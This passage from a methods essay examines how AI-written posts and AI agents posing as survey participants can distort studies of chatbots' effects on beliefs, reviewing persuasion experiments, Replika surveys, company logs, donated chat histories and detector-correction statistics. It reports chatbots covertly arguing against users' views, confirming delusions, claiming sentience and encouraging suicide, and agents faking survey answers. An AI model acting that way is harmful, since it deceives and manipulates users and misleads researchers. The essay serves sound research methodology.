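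The methods section again mentions no check for machine-written posts. A rise of half a percentage point is one extra post in 200, so a small amount of AI text classified as lonely could produce it. But the ChatGPT users could also have used a chatbot to write their posts, and their language changed less than the Replika users' language did, so AI-written posts are not the most likely explanation.

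It is more plausible that people began writing about different subjects. By definition, nobody in the study had posted in a Replika forum during the "before" year, but the methods don't describe excluding those forums from the "after" year. Someone who has been lonely for years may mention it on Reddit only after finding a forum where people talk about loneliness, so their language would change even if their feelings didn't. Some people had probably also used Replika for months before they first posted about it, so part of the "before" year may not be a true baseline.

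Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. They received 573 responses to their recruitment form, asked questions to check that respondents used the apps, and excluded people whose answers were inconsistent. Several interviewees described both comfort and withdrawal from other people, which may explain the Reddit results. But they were recruited separately, so the interviews can't show whether the people in the Reddit data meant what they posted.

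One interviewee said that he and his Replika argue with people online "like a team". This is direct evidence that users of AI companions sometimes bring AI into their posts. It also shows why interviews need checking, because Kindroid, a different app, is the only one listed for him in the paper's participant list. He may have used "Replika" as a general word for a companion.

Other researchers have read forum posts to find out what kinds of harm occur. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes such studies on harassment and encouragement of self-harm by Replika, emotional dependence on it, and teenagers' overreliance on Character.AI. Contamination is less of a problem for a list of harms than for a percentage, since one genuine case shows that a harm exists. But the researcher has to establish that the case is genuine, ideally by seeing the conversation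 itself.

### Thirty testimonials about Replika

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Machine-written answers are very unlikely to explain the result. The researchers collected the data in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, and people coded the answers by hand. The survey paid $20 and the paper describes no attention checks, so some respondents may have been dishonest. But a person who clicks yes to everything won't produce an unprompted account of a suicidal crisis. The same survey would be much riskier today, because 40 to 60 minutes of questions, 13 of them open-ended, give people a strong reason to paste in answers from a chatbot.

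The result has other weaknesses. Someone who credits Replika with saving their life is guessing what they would have done without it. The survey also left out anyone who had given up on the app within a month, including people it might have harmed. 404 Media found Reddit users posting screenshots of their Replikas encouraging suicide. The 3% is not a success rate, because the paper doesn't report how many of the students had been suicidal. The paper is also inconsistent about what Replika halted, since its abstract describes "suicidal ideation" (suicidal thoughts) and its results section describes attempts.

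In November 2025 the same journal published a criticism by Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz, which their research group at the University of Vermont summarises in SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*. Zimmerman and Ruiz argued that the paper left out how the company markets Replika and how people use it, and accepted the company's account too readily. Many people come to the app for romantic or sexual roleplay, so its users may differ from those of other chatbots.

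The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a blog post from the critics' side, reproduces the researchers' answer. They wrote that marketing was outside the study's scope, that 50% of participants were male and 37% female, and that a comparison with ChatGPT made no sense for data from 2021. They also said they had contacted Replika only for information their ethics board needed. When the critics objected that the lead author runs an AI education company, the researchers replied that she founded it in 2023 and that it had no connection to the study. They had already named a Stanford seed grant as the funding source in a correction to the original paper.

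The critics mentioned ChatGPT to show that Replika may attract a different kind of user. The date rules out ChatGPT as a source of false answers, but it doesn't address that point, and the sample's gender balance doesn't settle why people chose the app. The critics make a strong case about who was in the sample, but they have less evidence for their harsher claim that the researchers misled readers on purpose. Outsiders can't easily reread the 30 testimonials, because the data are available only on request, and The Luddite's author reports asking in February 2024 and getting no answer.

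Later accounts have made the finding sound stronger. According to The Luddite, a podcast host interviewing Replika's chief executive spoke of reducing suicides "by something like 25% or more", and the lead author said in another interview that her work had "proven" that AI companions can halt suicidal thoughts. The app's welcome screens cite the study as finding stimulation of human relationships, "not displacement", but 13% of the 30 participants who credited Replika with preventing suicide, and 8% of the other participants, reported displacement.

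Researchers have repeated the finding too. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* gives the figure as 3% of "Replika users", without mentioning that they were all students. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) takes the survey as a sign that companions may be a "lifeline" for students in acute distress, though it calls for careful study. The testimonials show only that some users sincerely believe Replika saved them, but that is a good reason to study carefully whether it did.

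### A procedure for forum evidence

A researcher using forum posts should start by sampling accounts, not posts. Suppose 100 people post in a forum, five of them 200 times each and the rest twice each. Those five would supply 84% of the posts, so if they used AI to write them, most of the data would be machine-written. The researcher should list every account that posted during a set period and choose from them at random. Selecting top-ranked posts or searching for dramatic stories by keyword would favour unusual cases. It also helps to draw comparison accounts from similar forums that have nothing to do with chatbots.

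Next, the researcher should collect what each account's owner wrote before they started using the chatbot. If the owner mentions when they started, that date is a better dividing line than their first post about the chatbot. To avoid mistaking a new topic for a new belief, the researcher should compare posts from forums that the person used both before and after starting. Accounts with no earlier posts belong in a separate group, because the researcher can't use them to measure a change.

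The researcher should then run an AI-text detector and analyze the posts with and without the ones it flags, since some flagged posts may be invented and others may come from the people AI influenced most. Many accounts have posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the researcher can run the detector on these to measure its false positive rate for these writers.

Suppose the sample has 200 accounts, and the posts from 60 of them suggest that the owner adopted a belief after starting to use a chatbot. Without the flagged posts, only 25 accounts still show the change. The rate is then between 12.5% and 30%, depending on how many of the other 35 owners really adopted the belief.

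To find out, the researcher can invite a random selection of them to a live video interview, since a chatbot could answer a written message. The researcher can ask what they thought before, what they think now, who wrote the posts and whether they would share the original conversations. If 12 of 20 interviewees hold the belief, that suggests about 21 of the 35 do. Adding the 25 gives 46 of 200, or 23%. With so few interviews, the figure could easily be anywhere from 19% to 27%. This estimate also assumes that the 25 meant what they wrote, so it would be wise to interview some of them too.

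Many people will not reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. The researcher should report how many refused and compare their posts with those of people who agreed. Approaching members can also damage a community. Moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have objected to "unapproved, behind-the-scenes outreach", so it is best to ask a community's moderators first. Some of the people contacted may be unwell, so the study needs an ethics review and a plan for helping them.

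Finally, the researcher should claim only what the remaining evidence supports, which in this example is a change of belief among roughly a fifth to a quarter of the accounts in these forums. The researcher can attribute the change to the chatbot only if similar comparison accounts changed less, and even then other differences between the groups might explain it. The figure also doesn't apply to chatbot users in general, because most of them never post about their chatbots. Lopez's evidence likewise supports a narrower claim than her title. In one careful reader's judgement, at least 115 accounts came to post mostly AI-written text about their chatbots in 2025, and perhaps 80 of them had earlier posts to compare it with.

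## Study designs that hold up better

An experiment can test whether a chatbot changes people's beliefs by randomly assigning who talks to it. Outside an experiment, people choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have been changing their minds. A researcher who finds that a fifth of the accounts in a forum adopted a belief after they started using a chatbot therefore can't say that the chatbot caused the change.

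### Random assignment and machine participants

Suppose 1,000 participants sign up for an experiment, and software is answering for 60 of them. The researcher randomly assigns half to a persuasive chatbot and half to a chat about gardening. On average, both groups get the same share of AI enthusiasts and of people who already hold the belief being studied, and each gets about 30 of the participants whose answers come from software.

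Self-selection into AI use is gone, but all 60 machine participants are still in the data. They can shrink the estimated effect, or inflate it if they answer as though the chatbot convinced them. Researchers have to guard against them through other parts of the design, such as who can join and what participants have to do.

### What an experiment records at each step

In most persuasion experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot, and rate the statement again. Some researchers ask for another rating weeks or months later, or give participants a chance to act on their new view.

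A survey agent can easily fake the first rating by inventing a person and answering as that person would. The rating is still useful for screening because it comes before the treatment.

An agent can also hold the conversation, but the conversation gives the researcher more evidence than any other step. Each participant writes several messages, and the researcher can check them for AI writing and record how long each one took. Because participants write these messages during the treatment, reporting the results with and without the suspicious participants is safer than excluding them.

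The second rating is the weakest point. The agent has just read arguments for one side, so it can predict how a persuaded person's rating would change. Humans could also give the answer they think is expected, but one experiment suggests that most do not. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults from Prolific talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot carried no label, but by only 6.3 points when participants first read that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and saw its instructions. People who wanted to give the expected answer should have moved more once they knew what it was, though they may not have assumed that the researchers wanted the same answer as the campaign the chatbot claimed to represent.

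A delayed follow-up is harder to fake because the same account has to return, and an AI agent answering the survey needs a record of its answers from months earlier. Without that record, the agent will generate a new answer, which adds noise to the data but doesn't create a false lasting effect.

An action is most informative when the participant has to give something up to take it. Choosing a product, the outcome in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), is closer to everyday behaviour than a rating is, but an agent can click on a product as easily as on an answer. Donating money is a better test, because someone who runs agents for profit would want them to keep it. Those agents would give nothing in either group, which would make the effect look smaller. But an agent with no instructions about money might still donate its owner's bonus after reading a good argument.

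### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used all of these measures. In four experiments, 6,923 people from Prolific chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without knowing which. The first three experiments were about British policy questions. In the first two, AI moved opinion about 14 points further on a 100-point scale than a chat on a neutral topic did. It moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions.

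The researchers disabled copying and pasting for all participants to keep AI-written text out of the conversations. The chat closed if either side was inactive for four minutes, and a language model screened out participants who weren't engaging. These measures would stop most people from pasting in a chatbot's replies. They are weaker against AI agents, because some can fill in text boxes in a browser without pasting, and one that wrote sensible replies would probably pass the engagement screen. The researchers report no separate test for automated participants in the main text. Outsiders can't test the full set of conversations, because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow the transcripts to be shared, and the researchers published only 24 examples.

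Contamination is nevertheless an unlikely explanation for the main result. If no human had changed their mind, machine participants would have had to supply at least 14% of the conversations to produce a 14-point effect, even if every one of them moved across the entire scale. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, 6% of Prolific responses failed an AI test. At that rate, machine participants could explain AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters only if they rated the statement 77 points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a debater (4.6 / 0.06).

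However, people could take part several times in the first three experiments, and they averaged about four conversations each. If agents came back more often than people did, agents would account for a larger share of the conversations than of the participants.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to an AI model or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. For machine participants alone to account for AI's effect, they would have to make up at least 21% of the sample, even if they all gave the full £1 after talking to the AI and nothing after the neutral chat.

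The donations show that people acted on what they had just heard, but not necessarily that their beliefs changed. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

The researchers also asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain by inattention or by participants saying what researchers wanted to hear. That is a good argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but we can't tell from it how much of the other 11 points was real persuasion that faded and how much was politeness.

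The lasting effect of 1.9 points is also small enough for contamination to matter. If 6% of the answers came from agents, and those agents showed an effect of 32 points, about as large as that of Westwood's agent, they could account for all of it. But the same agents would have had to return months later and give answers consistent with their earlier shift, so contamination is an unlikely explanation, though still a reason for caution.

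### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Paying people to debate a policy with a chatbot shows the effect of a conversation they might never have had otherwise. To measure the effect of ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own general-purpose chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After participants had used the chatbot for about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

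For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot did this only when the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

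The eight weeks of covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

The researchers ran the chatbot, so they could see what each participant had read. They had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, which raised the share to 60%. Without the logs, they might have concluded that people had resisted arguments many of them had never seen.

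The covert group's effect was smaller partly because people rarely met the arguments, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who met an argument because they were in that group, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

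The recruitment method made fake accounts difficult to create. Each invitation went to an address in the official voter records and contained a single-use code. However, the methods section describes no test for automated participants, and the payments gave real participants a reason to cheat. They earned $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, which a browser agent could have held for them.

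If some participants had software do the weekly chats but filled in the $10 final survey themselves, they would have missed the covert arguments but read the open one. This would lower the estimate for the covert arguments without changing the estimate for the open one, so it could in principle create the gap between them. But more than 90% of participants would have had to cheat this way to shrink an effect of 0.36 to 0.034. Agents that faked everything are no better an explanation for the 21 points, because they would have had to make up at least 21% of the open-conversation group.

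Timing is a more serious problem for the comparison. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect in the same survey as the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before being surveyed. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though this group was not random. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. So nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted. If the effect faded as fast as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 3 points would remain after several months.

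An earlier test by the same team shows how much results can differ between samples. In that test, 1,000 people on Prolific each had one conversation with a chatbot, about either basic income or something else. The chatbot used two AI models, which shifted opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, well above the 0.36 among the invited voters.

Machine participants alone could not explain the higher figures on Prolific if they made up 6% of the sample. If the humans there moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the machines would have had to move by about 3.7 to bring the average up to 0.56, which is further than the five-point answer scale allows. Another possible reason for the difference is that the voters had answered questions about basic income for weeks, which may have made their opinions firmer.

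### Conspiracy beliefs and larger samples

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held. The reduction was still there two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a review in which the average reduction across nine randomised trials was 0.45 standard deviations.

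These experiments need participants who already hold an unusual belief, and bogus respondents are especially common among people who report one. Someone who claims to believe a conspiracy theory just to qualify has no such belief to change. If these respondents answer at random the second time, their ratings will fall in both groups, so researchers without a control group would mistake the fall for persuasion. With a control group, such respondents only make the effect look smaller. A control group does not correct for an AI agent that pretends to be convinced.

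*Just the Facts* (2026), which reports two newer experiments on conspiracy beliefs, addresses part of this problem through screening. Participants had to pass attention checks and a writing test, and a classifier checked that they had described an actual conspiracy belief. The researchers also excluded people who failed a CAPTCHA. In the second experiment, they dropped 88 people who said the AI had summarized their belief inaccurately. That check could expose someone who pasted in a theory without reading it, but a careful agent would pass.

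Comparing several treatments within one sample helps guard against machine participants, while enlarging the sample does not. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Random answers would shrink the measured effects of the models and the advertisements by the same proportion, so their order would not change. A researcher can therefore be more confident about which treatment works better than about how well either one works.

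### Long trials of chatbot use

Many claims about AI and belief concern months of daily use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. Every participant used a chatbot, and the researchers randomly assigned its type, such as text or voice, and the kind of task. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people.

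The trial can't show that chatbots caused either change, because it had no group without a chatbot. As the researchers acknowledge, the holidays or the season could explain the drop in loneliness. They also compared people by how long they used the chatbot each day, but participants chose this themselves. Random assignment removes self-selection only from what the researcher assigns, so this comparison has the same weakness as a survey of heavy and light users.

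A study that runs for weeks gives researchers far more data for spotting AI agents than a single survey does. But strict participation rules can increase the proportion of agents in the sample, because software doesn't get bored and skip tasks as people do. Suppose 980 people and 20 agents start a trial, and half of the people miss too many daily tasks. Removing those people leaves 490 people and 20 agents, so the agents' share rises from 2% to nearly 4%.

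Such losses are common. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) excluded 644 people from one analysis for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey and 101 for using the chatbot too little. Rules like these carry the same risk of bias as deleting people who fail a late attention check.

In another experiment in the same paper, people talked to either a human or an AI. The researchers excluded 71 participants from the human group and 29 from the AI group because the participant or their partner had sent fewer than three messages. They then repeated the analysis with everyone who had talked to their assigned partner, and the results did not change substantially. Any long trial should report this check, ideally with everyone originally assigned.

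### Company logs

Usage logs avoid the main incentive to cheat, because nobody pays people to have the logged conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. AI models labelled the conversations, so the researchers could count patterns without reading people's private messages.

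Sharma and colleagues separated conversations that could distort someone's beliefs from those with signs that this had happened. Severe cases of the first kind, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, made up 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user's beliefs had been distorted appeared in 0.048%, or about 720 conversations. Users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", or described acting on a false belief by ending a relationship or confronting someone.

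The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because many people whose beliefs changed would never mention it to the chatbot. Missed cases do lower the count, but false positives also matter at such low rates. If the labelling model wrongly flagged one conversation in 4,000, it would produce about 375 false cases, over half of the 720. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is good enough to describe broad patterns, but it can't rule out an error rate of one in 4,000.

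A log proves that an account sent certain messages and received certain replies, but not that the account's owner typed the messages or meant them. Some users run scripts, write fiction or test what the chatbot will say. Even a sincere message shows only what the person thought at that moment. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user came back the next day and dismissed the earlier conversation. They also had no comparison group to show what users would have believed without Claude.

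The other limitation is access to the data. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. Outsiders can reuse their published labelling instructions but can't run them on the same conversations. Even inside the company, ordinary conversations were available only for a limited time. To study changes over a year, the team had to use conversations that users had rated, which may include an unusual number of problematic ones. The share of potentially distorting conversations rose in those data, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

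### Donated chat histories

Researchers outside the companies can ask users for their chat logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected histories from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of whom came through a support organisation, the Human Line Project. The histories contain 391,562 messages, enough to follow how a person's ideas developed, which a single post or survey answer could not show.

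A language model labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting itself as sentient. The labelling model agreed with the majority of human readers on 77.9% of a test set. For the most sensitive labels, two of the researchers checked every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts, so unchecked labels could have overstated how often people expressed violent thoughts.

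Somebody could edit a chat history before donating it, or have a model write the whole thing. Moore and colleagues' best protection against this was evidence from outside the logs. Journalists had investigated the real events behind some of the cases, and interviews with many of the participants matched their logs. This kind of checking is feasible for a study of 19 people, but it wouldn't be for a study of many thousands.

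The sample can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out histories without signs of delusion. It also can't show that the chatbot caused the delusions, because the researchers had no medical diagnoses for most participants and the logs often covered only part of a person's chatbot use. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers, which would let them compare people who recovered with people who didn't.

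Researchers can also use donated histories to test newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and records how current models continue them. The models still showed behaviours linked to such spirals. Machine participants can't distort this result, because the test measures what the chatbot writes and collects no new human answers. It therefore doesn't measure whether a person would believe the chatbot.

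### Choosing a design

For most questions about whether AI changes beliefs, the best value is a randomised experiment that people can't sign themselves up for, with saved transcripts of the conversations and a follow-up at least a month later. The follow-up is worth including even when money is short, because it costs far less than the rest of the study and its answers are the hardest for an agent to fake. Field experiments cost much more. Velez and colleagues' participants could each earn about $56 over eight weeks. Paying all 3,160 of them the full amount would have cost about $177,000, not including the cost of building and running a chatbot.

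| Design | Cost | Resistance to machine participants | Belief question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session experiment on an opt-in panel | Low; a few pounds per person | Weak for the final rating; better if researchers check the chat messages | Does a conversation change what people say straight afterwards? |
| The same, with a delayed follow-up and a real donation | Moderate; takes months | Fairly good; agents must return, remember and give up money | Does the change last, and do people act on it? |
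| Field experiment with invited people and the researchers' own chatbot | High | Good against extra accounts; weaker against real people who automate their chats | Does a chatbot change views in everyday use? |
| Long trial with assigned chatbot use | High; many people drop out | Mixed; more behaviour to check, but agents outlast people | Do weeks of use change people, if one group has no chatbot? |
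| Company usage logs | Low for the company; closed to most others | Good against paid fakes; scripts and role-play remain | How often do chatbots endorse false beliefs, and how often do users say they accept them? |
| Donated chat histories | Moderate; a lot of work per person | Good if interviews or outside records confirm the events | How did a belief develop in this person's conversations? |

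## Estimating the effect when some machine-written evidence remains

Even a carefully designed study will probably contain some undetected machine-written answers, but a researcher can still work out how far they could have moved the result. If the researcher has a detector with known error rates, they can estimate how many answers are machine-written. Otherwise, they can use an upper limit on the share of machine-written answers to bound what people answered. These bounds are often wide, but the researcher can narrow them by finding out how survey agents answer the same questionnaire.

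### Correcting a count for detector errors

The answers that a detector flags include machine-written answers it caught and human answers it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

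Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 13% of 1,000 answers. The true share of machine-written answers is (13 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 14.1%, or 141 answers. The detector would catch 113 of those and wrongly flag 17 of the other 859, which adds up to the 130 it flagged.

The formula corrects the count but can't identify which answers are machine-written. The 14.1% also includes polished answers that report a person's own view, so it is not yet a contamination rate.

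The result is only as accurate as the two error rates, which can vary a lot between kinds of text. If the detector catches only 40% of the machine-written answers in this survey, the true share is 28.9%. If it wrongly flags 10% of these respondents' own writing, the true share is 4.3%. If it wrongly flags 13%, there may be no machine-written answers.

When a detector is weak, a small error in its assumed false positive rate can cause a large error in the estimated share of agents. SPABD caught 27.7% of agents at a 5% false positive rate, so if 10% of respondents were agents, it would flag about 7.3% of all respondents. A researcher who assumed a 6% false positive rate would then estimate that 5.9% of respondents were agents.

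The platform audit by Zhang and colleagues gives both error rates for a real survey. Their five tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people who took the survey in person. The tests caught every agent that worked alone without inside knowledge of them, but only 66.7% of runs by one commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas, when a person helped it. On Mechanical Turk, the tests flagged 41% of responses. The corrected share of agent responses there is about 40% if the tests catch every agent and 60% if they catch two-thirds. On Prolific, the tests flagged 6%, and the corrected share is 3.7% or 5.6% under the same two assumptions. Both Prolific estimates are uncertain because they depend on so few flagged responses.

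The margin of error should include uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper raised similar points. The researchers had measured its error rates on only 164 pairs and wanted to apply them to 65,704, so they repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates from the range consistent with the small test. In the example with 13% flagged, the 95% interval is about 11% to 17% if the researcher ignores uncertainty in the error rates. It widens to about 10% to 18% if the researcher includes that uncertainty and measured the rates on 100 human and 100 machine-written answers.

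If the detector's sensitivity is unknown, one option is to assume that it misses nothing. The estimate is then a minimum, provided that the false positive rate is right. In the example, it is 11.2% instead of 14.1%. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) made this assumption for research papers and took the false positive rate from papers written in 2020 to 2022.

The correction can't recover the true share of machine-written answers when the detector flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker that caught roughly a fifth of the problems in other AI agents' conversations and flagged none in one batch. If the researcher is confident that the detector has 20% sensitivity, zero flags among 500 answers would still make a true share above about 3% unlikely.

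*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. Its 20% figure applied to types of problem, while the flagged share applied to individual turns in a conversation. A survey researcher would make the same mistake by using a detector's per-answer error rate to correct a count of respondents.

### A correction applied to five million web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published in October 2026, applies this approach in full. The researchers analysed 5.1 million pages to find what share contained text that AI had written or edited. The pages came from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, taken between January 2019 and August 2026.

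The researchers estimated false positives from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, when AI had written very little of the web. They had set the threshold of their main detector, the open version of Pangram, so that it flagged 1% of human-written text in standard test collections. It flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The mistakes were concentrated on particular sites, so the detector may have been reacting to page templates rather than to the writing.

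The open detector flagged 7.9% of a random sample of these old pages, although the true share of machine-written pages was close to zero. Using the 1% false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5% in the formula would have raised the estimate to 9.7%, making the error worse.

Sensitivity was harder to estimate, because nobody knows which recent pages AI wrote. The researchers used collections of text labelled as AI-written, and the detector detected between 66% and 100% of the English text, depending on the collection. They left out a collection that overlapped with the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the sensitivity for fully AI-written English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and made the final estimate about a fifth too low. For other languages they had only one collection, written by models from around 2023, and the detector identified 36% of it.

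They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages. It would add information only if its mistakes differed from the main detector's, and on human text they did. But Binoculars did much worse on real pages than in tests. It had caught 36% to 73% of the AI text in the test collections, yet it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that the main detector flagged.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimated the AI share and the detectors' error rates together. It allowed the false positive rate to vary with a page's language, length, type of web address and number of links from other sites. They estimate an AI share of 23.6% for August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and 8.1 points a year after that.

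That interval understates the uncertainty. A detector may flag more pages than it used to because AI is writing more, or because the detector makes more mistakes on newer human writing. The researchers assumed that the error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Assuming that the rates never changed raised the estimate to 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they instead let the false positive rate drift gradually. This fitted about as well as a single change, but put the latest share anywhere from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The rise is well supported, but the "one in four" figure depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

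An uncorrected count gives a very different figure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same open detector on English-language pages for Pew and reported in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that 10% showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026. Among pages from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of the .com pages in Pew's sample and 5.2% of the English .com pages in the larger study. Because the two teams used the same detector, they must have selected pages, extracted the text or set the threshold differently. The larger study estimates that its detector would flag 13% to 19% of a set of pages more like Pew's. It describes this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range.

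A false positive rate therefore depends on the whole procedure, so researchers can't copy it from another study of the same detector. When they measure it on a forum's old posts, they should prepare those posts exactly as they prepare the new ones. The one-in-four figure doesn't apply to forums, because the study left out pages with under 500 characters of text and covers little social media.

### Bounds that need no detector

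A researcher with no reliable detector can still learn something about the human answers if they know an upper limit on the share of bad data. Horowitz and Manski showed this in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), later published as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995).

Suppose 180 of 1,000 responses (18%) endorse a belief, and at most 100 responses are machine-made. If all 100 endorse the belief, the people who hold it number 80 out of 900, or 8.9%. If none do, they number 180 out of 900, or 20%. The human share must lie between those two figures. In general, where p is the highest plausible contamination rate:

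lowest human share = (observed share − p) / (1 − p)

highest human share = observed share / (1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, the lowest share is zero, and if the second gives more than 100%, the highest is 100%.

The upper limit on p should be generous, because the bounds may not contain the true value if the real contamination exceeds that limit. Horowitz and Manski quote a 1986 work on statistics, written long before chatbots, that considered 1% to 10% gross errors normal in routine data. In the example, raising the limit from 10% to 15% widens the range to between 3.5% and 21.2%.

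For rare beliefs, the bounds can include zero. If 3% of responses endorse a belief and up to 5% of all responses might be contaminated, the share of human respondents who endorse it could be anything from 0% to 3.2%. The survey can't show that even one person holds the belief, so the researcher would have to find and interview some of the respondents who endorsed it.

These bounds describe only the people who answered for themselves. That is fine if survey agents with their own accounts produced the other responses, since no participant's view is missing. But when real people paste in answers, the researcher loses their views, which may differ from everyone else's. Horowitz and Manski call this case "corrupted" data, and their bounds for it are wider, at the observed share plus or minus p. In the example, the share of all 1,000 people who hold the belief could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

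### When the sign of an effect is secure

The same reasoning works for experiments. Suppose 46% of the chatbot group and 40% of the control group agree with a statement, and up to 10% of the responses in each group are contaminated. The share of human respondents who agree is then between 40% and 51.1% in the chatbot group and between 33.3% and 44.4% in the control group. The effect could be anywhere from 40 − 44.4 = −4.4 points to 51.1 − 33.3 = +17.8 points, so the researcher can't rule out that the chatbot made people agree less.

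Subtracting the highest control share from the lowest chatbot share gives a general formula for the smallest effect:

smallest effect = (observed gap − p) / (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is smaller than the observed gap. So in the worst case, the direction of a 6-point effect is secure only if contamination is below 6% in each group.

Sampling error makes the test stricter. With 1,000 participants in each group, the 95% interval for a 6-point gap is about 1.7 to 10.3 points. The researcher should compare p with the lower end of that interval, so contamination would have to be below 1.7%. A larger sample raises this limit towards 6% but never beyond it.

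Knowing which responses are contaminated greatly narrows the range of possible effects. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the bounds for an experiment in which the researcher can identify these responses and treat them as missing. Suppose a perfect check flags 5% of the responses in each group, and agreement among the remaining responses is 46% in the chatbot group and 40% in the control group. The people behind the flagged responses could all agree or all disagree, so agreement is between 43.7% and 48.7% in the whole chatbot group and between 38% and 43% in the whole control group. The effect is then between 0.7 and 10.7 percentage points. If the researcher could not identify the contaminated 5%, and the shares observed across all responses were 46% and 40%, the range would be −4 to +16 points.

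When the check is given after the treatment, this method is safer than deleting everyone who fails, because the researcher doesn't have to assume that the people who fail are like everyone else. It still assumes that the check finds every bad response.

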